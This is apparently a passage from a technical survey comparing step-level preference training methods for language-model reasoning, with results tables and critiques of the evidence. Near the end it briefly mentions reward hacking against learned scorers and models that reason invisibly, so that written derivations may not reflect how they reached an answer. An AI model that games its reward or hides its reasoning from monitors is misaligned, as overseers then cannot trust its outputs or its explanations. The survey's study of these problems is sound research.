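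When the search reaches a final answer, it returns the path it selected. Each step on this path becomes a chosen text, and all its siblings become rejected texts, including those that survived the pruning and even some that scored higher than the chosen step. In the small tree, if the search selected the path B, C, E, B would be chosen and A rejected, despite A's higher success rate. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss on these pairs. At test time the model writes a single chain of thought, with no search.

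The tests covered questions that require combining several facts (Bamboogle, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA), fact verification (Fever, Feverous and VitaminC) and simple arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The table gives averages over all seven datasets.

| Model | No search (%) | Tree search (%) | Imitating the selected paths (%) | Chain of Preference Optimization (%) | Seconds per question with tree search | Seconds per question after training |
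|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 36.0 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 1,749 | 38 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 41.4 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 2,187 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 4,229 | 48 |

The trained models were about as accurate as the search and answered 57.5 times faster on average. They were 4.3 points more accurate than the untrained models. On SVAMP, the only mathematical test, the gains were 8.3, 9.7 and 4.0 points. Each test used at most 300 questions, so Mistral's 4.0-point gain on SVAMP amounts to about 12 problems.

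The search never checks its answers against known ones, and with LLaMA2-7B it was right only 39% of the time. If it did no better on the training questions, most of the chosen steps came from paths that ended in a wrong answer. Training on them still helped. Lee and colleagues later found, similarly, that training on pairs in which both answers were wrong could improve a model slightly. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier reasoning rather than more accurate steps.

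Zhang and colleagues don't train on whole paths from the tree because two paths often share their first few steps, which cancel out of the DPO loss and so receive no training signal. On Bamboogle, the shared opening made up 28% of the text. The same cancellation is an advantage in Step-DPO, where it protects correct early steps. Chain of Preference Optimization avoids losing this signal by giving each step on the path its own pairs, so that the opening steps are also compared with their siblings.

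In an ablation on Bamboogle, DPO on step pairs did better than imitating the selected paths, while DPO on whole paths did worse. But Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the step-trained LLaMA2-7B answered three more of them correctly than the untrained model (32.0% against 29.6%). Another ablation varied which siblings of the chosen step to reject: only the lowest-rated one, all those rated below the chosen step, or all of them. This made little difference, so the ratings of individual steps seem to matter less than which path the search selects.

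### How Monte Carlo tree search values a step

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used to play chess and Go, searches more in branches that have given good results so far. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate a value for each step. The method runs five rounds of search per step, each with the following stages.

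**Selection.** Starting from the current prefix, the search repeatedly moves to the next step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c \, p_a \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}.$$

Here $Q_a$ is the estimated value of the step, $N$ counts the visits to the prefix, $N_a$ counts the visits to the step and $c$ is a constant. $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives to the step, reduced for long steps. The second term is a bonus for steps that the search has rarely tried. In the small tree, suppose that $Q_a$ is the success rate, $c = 1$ and $p_a = 0.3$ for both C and D. After eight visits to B, the bonus is 0.12 for C and 0.28 for D. C still has the higher total, 0.79 compared with 0.28 for D.

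**Expansion.** When the search reaches a leaf of the tree, the model writes new candidate steps. For mathematics, it writes five at the first step and three at each later step, to a maximum depth of four.

**Evaluation.** Each prefix gets a score with two parts. The first is 1 for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution. The second is the model's own confidence, measured as the probability it gives to the reply "correct" when prompted to judge whether the solution is heading in the right direction. A step's reward is the change in score it produces. The search continues to a final answer to show where the step leads.

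**Back-up.** The search then works back to the root, updating

$$Q_a \leftarrow r_a + \gamma V_a, \qquad V \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N_a Q_a}{\sum_a N_a},$$

where $r_a$ is the step's reward, $V_a$ is the value of the prefix with the step added and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value $V$ of a prefix is thus an average over its next steps, weighted by visits. Ignoring the confidence score and the discount, and counting only successes, C is worth $(4 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0)/6 = 0.67$.

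At each depth, the step with the highest $Q$ becomes the chosen text and its sibling with the lowest $Q$ becomes the rejected one. Since these labels are noisy, Xie and colleagues soften them according to how often the search visited each step:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}.$$

$N_w$ and $N_l$ are the numbers of visits to the chosen and rejected steps, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their log-ratios. The loss for a pair is lowest when $\beta\Delta = \log(N_w/N_l)$. With four visits against one, training moves $\beta\Delta$ towards 1.39 and no further, whereas plain DPO would keep increasing it. If the search visited the rejected step more often than the chosen one, the target is negative and training favours the rejected step. The selection rule makes this unlikely, but it could still happen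 because visit counts are small with only five rounds of search.

### What the model's self-evaluation adds

The model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a solution is correct unless the prompt also contains the known answer. Xie and colleagues measured how well it separates right solutions from wrong ones using AUC, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect separation. With the answer in the prompt, AUC was 74.7 on GSM8K and 76.6 on MATH. Without it, AUC fell to 62.0 on GSM8K and 48.1 on MATH, where the model's confidence was no better than random guessing.

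Most of the search's improvement over single solutions came from checking final answers. Before any preference training, Mistral-7B solved 75.9% of GSM8K problems with a single solution each. A search guided only by the correctness of final answers found a right answer for 84.4%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8%. The search figures depend on knowing the answers in advance, so they don't predict how well the model would do on new problems.

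### Online and offline results

Xie and colleagues compared two ways of collecting pairs. In offline training, the original model builds all the trees. In online training, the latest version of the model builds new trees as training proceeds. They also trained a model online on whole-answer pairs, using a similar amount of computation. All the models started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. CommonsenseQA, like ARC-Challenge, is a multiple-choice test.

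| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Step pairs, offline | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Whole-answer pairs, online | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Step pairs, online | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Step pairs, online, with worked solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

In mathematics, online training beat offline training by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. Whole-answer pairs did better than step pairs on MATH unless the search could also use worked solutions. The paper's headline gains of 5.9 and 5.8 points come from the version with worked solutions, and the main results don't include a whole-answer run that also used them.

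Online training had a clearer advantage on the multiple-choice questions, although the offline run used only 19% of the training data there, while the online run used 48%. On CommonsenseQA, models trained on step pairs scored nearly 12 points higher than those trained on whole-answer pairs. But a model trained to answer directly, with no written reasoning, scored 79.3% on that test, higher than any of the preference-trained models.

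Online training has a theoretical advantage. Suppose the current model often gives a bad answer that the original model almost never gave. Pairs from the original model will rarely contain this answer, so training on them will rarely penalise it. If the current model supplies the pairs, the bad answer soon appears as the rejected one. Xie and colleagues consider an idealised case with one best answer and $n$ inferior ones. They prove that online training leaves only the best answer after more than $n+1$ rounds, provided each round reduces the loss to zero.

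In practice, training rounds stop with the loss well above zero. Validation accuracy rose and fell in cycles, which the team attributes to a mediocre answer becoming less likely when paired with a better one, then more likely again when paired with a worse one.

Majority voting over many sampled solutions was also a strong alternative on MATH. It raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy above 35%, while the step-trained model scored about 32% with a single solution.

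One of the paper's successful examples shows that a correct final answer can be poor evidence of sound reasoning. The problem gives $f(x) = x^7 + ax^3 + cx$ and $f(5) = 3$, and asks for $f(-5)$. The trained model gives −3, which is correct because every power of $x$ is odd. But the reason it gives is that $f$ is a polynomial, and it writes the middle term as $-5a$ instead of $-125a$.

### Two changes to the loss

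Most of these methods discard the sizes of the values once they have chosen a pair, so a narrow win counts the same as a decisive one. Step-level Advantage Preference Optimization (Step-APO) changes this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CPL*, short for Critical Plan Step Learning, introduced it for trees whose steps are parts of a plan, with the full solution as the last step. The loss for a pair is

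$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - (V_w - V_l)\big),$$

where $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the values of the prefixes after the chosen and rejected steps. Their difference is the advantage gap, and it sets a margin that the model has to exceed. For plan steps the average gap was between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where a right final answer counts 1 and a wrong one −1. With a gap of 0.7, the factor that scales the pair's gradient starts at $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. When $\beta\Delta$ reaches 0.7, the factor is still 0.5, while in plain DPO it would have fallen to 0.33. Decisive steps therefore keep more of their influence as training goes on.

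Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-7B in three ways on the same search data to isolate the effect of the new loss. In their ablation, "Step-DPO" means plain DPO on step pairs from the tree, with no judge.

| Training | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| DPO on whole answers | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 |
| DPO on step pairs | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 |
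| Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

Moving from whole answers to step pairs gained only 0.2 points on MATH, while adding the margin gained another 2.7. Step-APO also did best on programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), though these tests have only 164 and 198 questions. The ablation doesn't include a run with the same margin for every pair. A margin strengthens training updates overall, so some of the 2.7-point gain might not depend on identifying which steps matter most.

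Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, or Tree Preference Optimization, rank several branches at once. Their loss adds up comparisons between all the responses in a list:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij} \log\sigma(r_i - r_j)\Big].$$

Each response has a quality score $v_i$ and a DPO reward $r_i$, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ on a pair of responses is larger when their scores differ more and when swapping them would change the top of the ranking. A second change gives more weight to differences between steps with similar meanings.

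Liao and colleagues rank complete solutions rather than single steps. They took the correct and wrong solutions from Lai and colleagues' dataset and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write eight more per problem, starting from points along the correct solution. ChatGPT then scored each solution from −100 to 100, with a correct solution for reference, so the ranking is based on ChatGPT's judgement rather than success counts from a search.

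A list of ten solutions contains many more comparisons than the single pair in the DPO baseline. To measure the effect of this extra data, the team also trained DPO on nine pairs per list, pairing the best solution with each of the others. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 71.9% for ordinary DPO, 72.7% for DPO with the extra pairs, 73.1% with the ranking loss, and 73.4% with both the ranking loss and step weighting. About half of the improvement came from using more pairs.

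The gains for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were larger, but its baseline is suspect. Before training, it scored 53.9% on MATH and only 33.9% on the much easier SVAMP, where DeepSeekMath scored 84.1%. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to present its answers properly.

### Wider search or more accurate labels

Wang and colleagues concede that methods based on the first wrong step may label pairs more accurately, but argue that these methods explore too few of the possible solutions. A search tree explores more of them. Zhang and colleagues obtained about 6,500 pairs from 200 questions, about 33 per question, including pairs at points where the model was already doing well.

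As in Self-Explore, success counts can penalise a correct step, such as B in the small tree, which a careful judge would approve. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* distinguishes labels based on such counts from labels of correctness. A tree can also pair two equally good steps because one had a lucky continuation, whereas a judge looking for the first error would flag neither.

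More accurate labels helped Xie and colleagues. Adding worked solutions to the search raised the share of accurate training signals, by their measure, from 81.2% to 97.9%, and accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. However, this experiment did not compare a search with a judge. Lai and colleagues' released code also gives GPT-4o a correct solution to consult, so some of a judge's accuracy may also come from having the solution.

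There is little evidence that wider exploration makes up for weaker labels. Critical Plan Step Learning and Self-Explore both used DeepSeekMath-7B. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Self-Explore scored 37.9% on MATH, the same as plain DPO on step pairs from the tree. The final version of Critical Plan Step Learning reached 41.6%, but it also used the Step-APO loss and a second round of search. On GSM8K, Self-Explore led 78.4% to 73.8%, perhaps because it also trained on human solutions. Neither method uses a judge, so this comparison is about the value of searching widely, not the accuracy of a judge's labels.

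How much the wrong labels matter probably depends on their cause. If the search picks at random between two equally good ways of writing a step, it will choose each about equally often over many problems, and the pairs will largely cancel out. But if the model has a consistent bias, such as trouble with large negative numbers, every tree will count against the same correct steps, and more searching with the same model will only repeat the error. For process reward models, the survey describes labels that require rollouts and a language model judge to agree. The same check could remove these biased pairs before training.

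## Full-Step-DPO and other methods that score every step

A step pair trains the model only on the step where two solutions diverge. Other methods score every step and train on all of them. Full-Step-DPO uses the scores as weights in DPO, while Step-KTO labels each step right or wrong instead of using pairs. Scoring every step by hand would cost too much, so both use automatic scores, which are often wrong.

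### Weighting each step by its score

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO throws away useful steps and needs GPT-4 or a person to find the first wrong one. They return to pairs of whole solutions, one right and one wrong, but change how hard training pushes on each step. The change applies directly to the DPO gradient, which becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\Big(\sum_i a_i^w\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^w \mid x, s_{<i}^w) - \sum_i a_i^l\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^l \mid x, s_{<i}^l)\Big)\Big].$$

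Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the usual DPO rewards of the two solutions ($\beta$ times the log-ratio), and $s_{<i}$ stands for the steps before step $i$. The weights $a_i$ are new. A process reward model gives each step a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and

$$a_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad a_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}.$$

Training most strongly raises the probability of high-scoring steps in the chosen solution and most strongly lowers that of low-scoring steps in the rejected solution. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the scores matter.

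The correct steps before the fork, which drop out of Step-DPO's gradient, still contribute to the gradient in Full-Step-DPO. Suppose the reward model gives the wrong solution to the congruence problem scores of 0.9 for steps 1 to 3 and 0.3 for steps 4 and 5. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the value Xu and colleagues used, each correct step gets 17.5% of the downward push, and steps 4 and 5 get 23.7% each. Equal weights would give each step 20%. The three correct steps still get more than half of the push, so Full-Step-DPO reduces the penalty on correct steps that Step-DPO set out to remove, but does not eliminate it.

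Steps that appear in both solutions also no longer cancel out. If the chosen solution also has five steps with equal scores, a shared correct step gets 20% of the upward push and 17.5% of the downward push, leaving a small net upward push. If the chosen solution has eight steps, the upward share falls to 12.5%, below the downward share, and training makes the correct step less likely.

Plain DPO and Step-DPO, which Xu and colleagues describe as the two extremes of their method, match those extremes only approximately. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, all steps in a solution get equal weights that add up to 1, so each step in a long solution counts for less than a step in a short one, whereas plain DPO does not adjust for length. With a very large $\gamma$, only the best step of the chosen solution and the worst step of the rejected one matter, but unlike in Step-DPO, the two may come from quite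 different places in their solutions.

### Turning rollouts into step scores

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for scoring steps automatically. A language model called the completer continues a solution several times from the end of each step. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, while its soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach it. If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

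Math-Shepherd used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. It then trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used the model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward model trained on final answers instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, later work makes the advantage of process rewards in reinforcement learning less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

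Full-Step-DPO simplifies the recipe by removing the extra rollouts. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2-7B-SFT and label every step by whether its solution's final answer is correct. The rest of that solution therefore serves as the step's only rollout. In the wrong solution to the congruence problem, all five steps get a 0, including the three correct ones.

Such crude labels are usable because training averages over them. If 40% of the sampled solutions that begin with a given step end correctly, the reward model's loss on that step is lowest when it outputs 0.4. The model therefore learns to estimate a step's value, generalising from similar steps because few recur word for word. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on final answers alone, yet its scores often matched people's judgements of individual steps.

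A correct step can have a low value, as one of Xu and colleagues' examples shows. Mike buys speakers and tyres for his car for $224.87 in total and decides against three CDs at $4.58 each. Two models correctly write that the CDs he didn't buy would cost $13.74, but then wrongly add this to the total. The reward model scores their correct statements 0.36 and 0.30. The model trained with Full-Step-DPO writes nearly the same sentence, saying that Mike "would have spent" $13.74, but leaves it out of the total. Its sentence scores 0.74. The scores seem to predict whether the next step will go wrong, although Xu and colleagues present them as an accurate reflection of correctness.

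### How Full-Step-DPO performed

To build the pairs, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept the four correct ones with the highest average scores and the four wrong ones with the lowest. Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gave 16 pairs per problem. The problems came from Lai and colleagues' dataset, without its GPT-4 labels. Each model trained for one pass over the pairs.

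| Starting model | Test | Before (%) | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) | Full-Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
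| Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO scored highest in all eight comparisons. On MATH, it beat Step-DPO by 1.6 and 3.2 points for the two weaker models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 points (15 and 25 problems) for the two stronger ones. The reward model may explain this pattern. Xu and colleagues built it from Qwen2-7B-SFT, which is far better at MATH than the weaker models, Mistral and Llama, so they learned from a stronger model's scores. The Step-DPO versions of Mistral and Llama also trained on Lai and colleagues' ready-made pairs instead of corrections sampled from the models themselves.

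The plain DPO baseline is not very informative. Plain DPO cut Qwen2-7B-SFT's GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to 27.3%, whereas Lai and colleagues' DPO run had slightly improved the same model's score on MATH. Such a large drop suggests that training was unstable, and a better-tuned baseline might have come much closer to Full-Step-DPO.

On the GaoKao and OCW problems used in the Step-DPO retest, Full-Step-DPO improved seven of eight scores, compared with two for Step-DPO. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 points, though both tests are small. On five sets of easier word problems, average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

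Xu and colleagues ran two ablations with Mistral. In the first, they labelled the reward model's training data with more rollouts per step, then had each reward model pick the best of 15 solutions. Accuracy changed by only about one point, so the copied labels, which took 8.5 hours of GPU time, worked about as well for this purpose as labels that took more compute. In the second, they varied $\gamma$. Accuracy was highest at a moderate value and fell when the weights were nearly equal, so the step scores contributed something beyond the choice of pairs.

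The scores were less useful for guiding a solution as the model wrote it. Choosing the reward model's top-scoring candidate at each step gave lower accuracy in most settings than a majority vote over complete solutions. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model can't reliably distinguish good early steps from bad ones. That is plausible, because the same opening steps appear in both right and wrong solutions and get both labels.

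### How noisy rollout labels are

Math-Shepherd checked its labelling method against human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate, though with so few steps the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. The completer had also trained on these problems. When the researchers removed them from its training data, its labels matched the human ones much less closely.

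As the number of continuations grew, the soft labels moved closer to the human labels, but the hard labels got worse, because a single continuation that reaches the right answer by luck is enough to get a wrong step labelled correct.

GSM8K is easy, and the noise is much worse on hard problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on labels from different sources. One test was ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model can't do well by approving everything. A second test measured how often each reward model picked a correct solution out of eight.

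| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Correct pick from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produced a better error-finder than labels from rollouts. The human labels produced an even better one with less than a third of the data, although they covered different solutions.

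The models' ranking changes with problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the model trained on Qwen's rollout labels beat both the judge-trained and the human-trained models. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the rollout-trained model classified 54% of the fully correct solutions as correct and located 12% of the errors, against 95% and 22% for the judge-trained model. One would expect this if completers often fail from correct steps in hard problems, which causes those steps to be labelled wrong. Self-Explore has the same weakness when it looks for the first pit.

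The rollout-trained model was slightly better than the others at picking solutions, though none of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues say this result doesn't match the other test because a model can do well at picking solutions by predicting the final answer, whether or not the steps are sound. Several published reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had drifted towards judging answers. This limitation also explains why the Math-Shepherd team could report that their labels beat PRM800K, because they compared the two by picking solutions. Xu and colleagues' ablation on the number of rollouts has the same limitation.

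To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left only about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Errors in the rollouts don't explain all the disagreement over the other 60%, since the judge makes mistakes too.

### Right and wrong labels without pairs

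Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, use a judge instead of rollouts and do not pair steps at all. Their method extends KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an alternative to DPO that needs only a label of good or bad for each text. For a step with log-ratio $u$, the value is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(u - z)) & \text{if the step is right,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z - u)) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

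Training maximises $v$, so it raises the log-ratio of right steps and lowers that of wrong ones. The reference point $z$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and the constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the two kinds of label. A second term of the same form applies to the complete solution and its final answer.

In the congruence problem, the answer term would push down all five steps of the wrong solution, while the step term would push steps 1 to 3 back up and step 4 further down. The step term thus gives correct steps in a failed solution some direct protection, which DPO and Full-Step-DPO do not.

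Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the steps using a reference solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds, sampling new solutions before each. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 53.4% to 63.2%, compared with 60.6% for plain KTO, which used only answer labels. The step labels thus added 2.6 points, or 13 problems. For two 70-billion-parameter models trained for one round, they added 0.6 and 1.0 points.

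In the same experiments, Lin and colleagues compared Step-DPO with Pang and colleagues' whole-answer method, which adds an imitation term to DPO. Lai and colleagues had not made this comparison. After one round, the whole-answer method scored 58.2% on the MATH problems, against 56.8% for Step-DPO, and it was also ahead on two small competition sets. The difference on MATH is only seven problems, and a larger Llama model helped build the step pairs, which may have made them less suitable for the small model. Still, with the better loss, whole-answer pairs did at least as well as step pairs.

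### One dataset, three ways of training

Step-KTO raises the question of whether pairing steps is worth the effort. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia, often several times. A step here is usually a search query with the thinking before it, or a final answer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained to predict these labels. A tree search then ranked alternative steps from the same point by the quality of the answers they led to, with a bonus for steps the reward model rated as good. This produced 15,877 step pairs.

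Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this data in three ways. The table gives averages over five question sets. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Training | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on step pairs | 34.5 | 44.1 |
| Imitation of the chosen steps | 30.2 | 39.1 |
| KTO on separate steps | 28.0 | 36.6 |

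DPO's lead is large, but the comparison with KTO isn't quite fair. Both runs made a single pass over the data, but KTO used a quarter of DPO's learning rate, so it may have learned less. According to the training settings, KTO also treated every chosen step as good and every rejected step as bad. A rejected step may only be the weaker of two sound ones, and KTO would still make it less likely. Step-KTO judges each step on its own to label it, which suits KTO better.

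Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the amount of training matters. After one round on whole answers, Pang and colleagues' pairwise method led KTO by 58.2% to 56.2% on MATH, but after three rounds KTO led by 60.6% to 55.4%. PRO-Step trained for only one round, so its result is weaker evidence against unpaired labels in general, though it is still good evidence for keeping pairs when the data come from siblings in a tree.

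### Whether the written steps become sounder

Final-answer accuracy can rise without any improvement in the written reasoning, and it is the only measure Xu and colleagues report for Full-Step-DPO. There is also reason to doubt that step scores like theirs would detect a flawed step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on such solutions. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K's human labels and 53.9% for the Qwen team's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the filtered data.

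Lin and colleagues measured soundness directly by having QwQ-32B-Preview look for errors in solutions with correct answers. It flagged 27.3% of these solutions before training, 21.1% after three rounds of plain KTO, and 19.9% after three rounds of Step-KTO. Given the two trained models' accuracy, the last two figures correspond to 64 of 303 solutions and 63 of 316. Answer labels alone therefore produced nearly all the improvement, and the extra 1.2 points from step labels are well within sampling error.

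Even the lower figure may not reflect real errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same QwQ model wrongly flagged about 21% of fully correct MATH solutions. At the same false-positive rate, it would have flagged about as many of Lin and colleagues' solutions as it did even if all of them were fully correct.

PRO-Step gives stronger evidence that step labels can help. Kim and colleagues built a second set of pairs from the same search trees, ranking steps only by how the answers turned out. The model trained on those pairs made at least one flawed step in 40.3% of its correct answers. Training on pairs that also used the reward model's verdicts lowered that share to 26.8% and raised the number of correct answers from 447 to 474 out of 1,500. In the training pairs, the verdicts also reduced the share of chosen attempts that were flawed but successful from 19.8% to 10.7%.

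But QwQ-32B provided both the training labels and the judgements in this test, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular criteria. It was instructed to label a step bad by default, even for only repeating earlier reasoning, so "flawed" does not always mean false. When Kim and colleagues compared its labels with those of people on 50 attempts, the two agreed on 84% of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on 81% of about 500 steps. Cohen's kappa between the two models, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 overall and 0.82 for final answers, but only 0.12 for the 50 steps that were purely reasoning. At least under these instructions, the two models hardly agreed on which reasoning was sound.

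ReasonRAG, a rival to PRO-Step, scores steps by the final answer, yet only 21.6% of its correct answers followed a flawed step. The difference from PRO-Step's rate could be due to chance, and ReasonRAG answered fewer questions correctly, but step labels are evidently not the only way to reduce flawed reasoning.

All these measurements concern the written text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Step labels can't cover reasoning that the model never writes down. If a model works out an answer internally and then writes a tidy derivation, a judge will approve the derivation whether or not it helped the model find the answer.

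## Iterative Step-DPO on long chains of thought

Most of the methods described so far were tested on models that write short solutions. Since 2025, reasoning models have written much longer ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, compared with 711 for GPT-4o. Developers train such models mainly by reinforcement learning on final answers, often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Step pairs therefore have to compete with GRPO as well as whole-answer DPO.

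### How GRPO learns from final answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper version of PPO. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict how well a partial answer will turn out. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to one question, gives each a reward $r_i$ and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

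*SPPO* (2026) shows that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share $p$ of the group is right, the advantage simplifies to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. With 4 right answers out of 16, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, but limits how much the model can change.

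GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it pushes down the correct steps in a wrong answer as hard as the error, just as whole-answer DPO does. Enough sampling can average this out. DeepSeek sampled about 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning. Each of the 10,400 updates used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

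GRPO can also give finer credit than the formula suggests. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and one right answer shares its first three steps word for word with a wrong one. The two updates to the shared steps cancel, so only the steps after them receive a net update. The original version of GRPO divides by answer length, which makes the cancellation exact only for answers of equal length. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO assigns credit to steps in this way whenever answers share a prefix, and reports that they often do in practice.

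*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately creates shared prefixes by sampling the group as a tree. If each continuation either succeeds or fails, the method's gradient has the same form as the gradient of DPO on step pairs, and only the weights differ. Other work adds explicit step rewards to GRPO's outcome advantage. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this to shorten chains of thought.

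### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

DeepSeek's researchers gave three reasons for not relying on process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to raise its score without reasoning better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

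*DeepSeek-R1* reports that process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small for the extra computation. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Xie and colleagues had used to make step pairs. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and when the researchers capped the branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and cautions that they don't prove the approaches unworkable.

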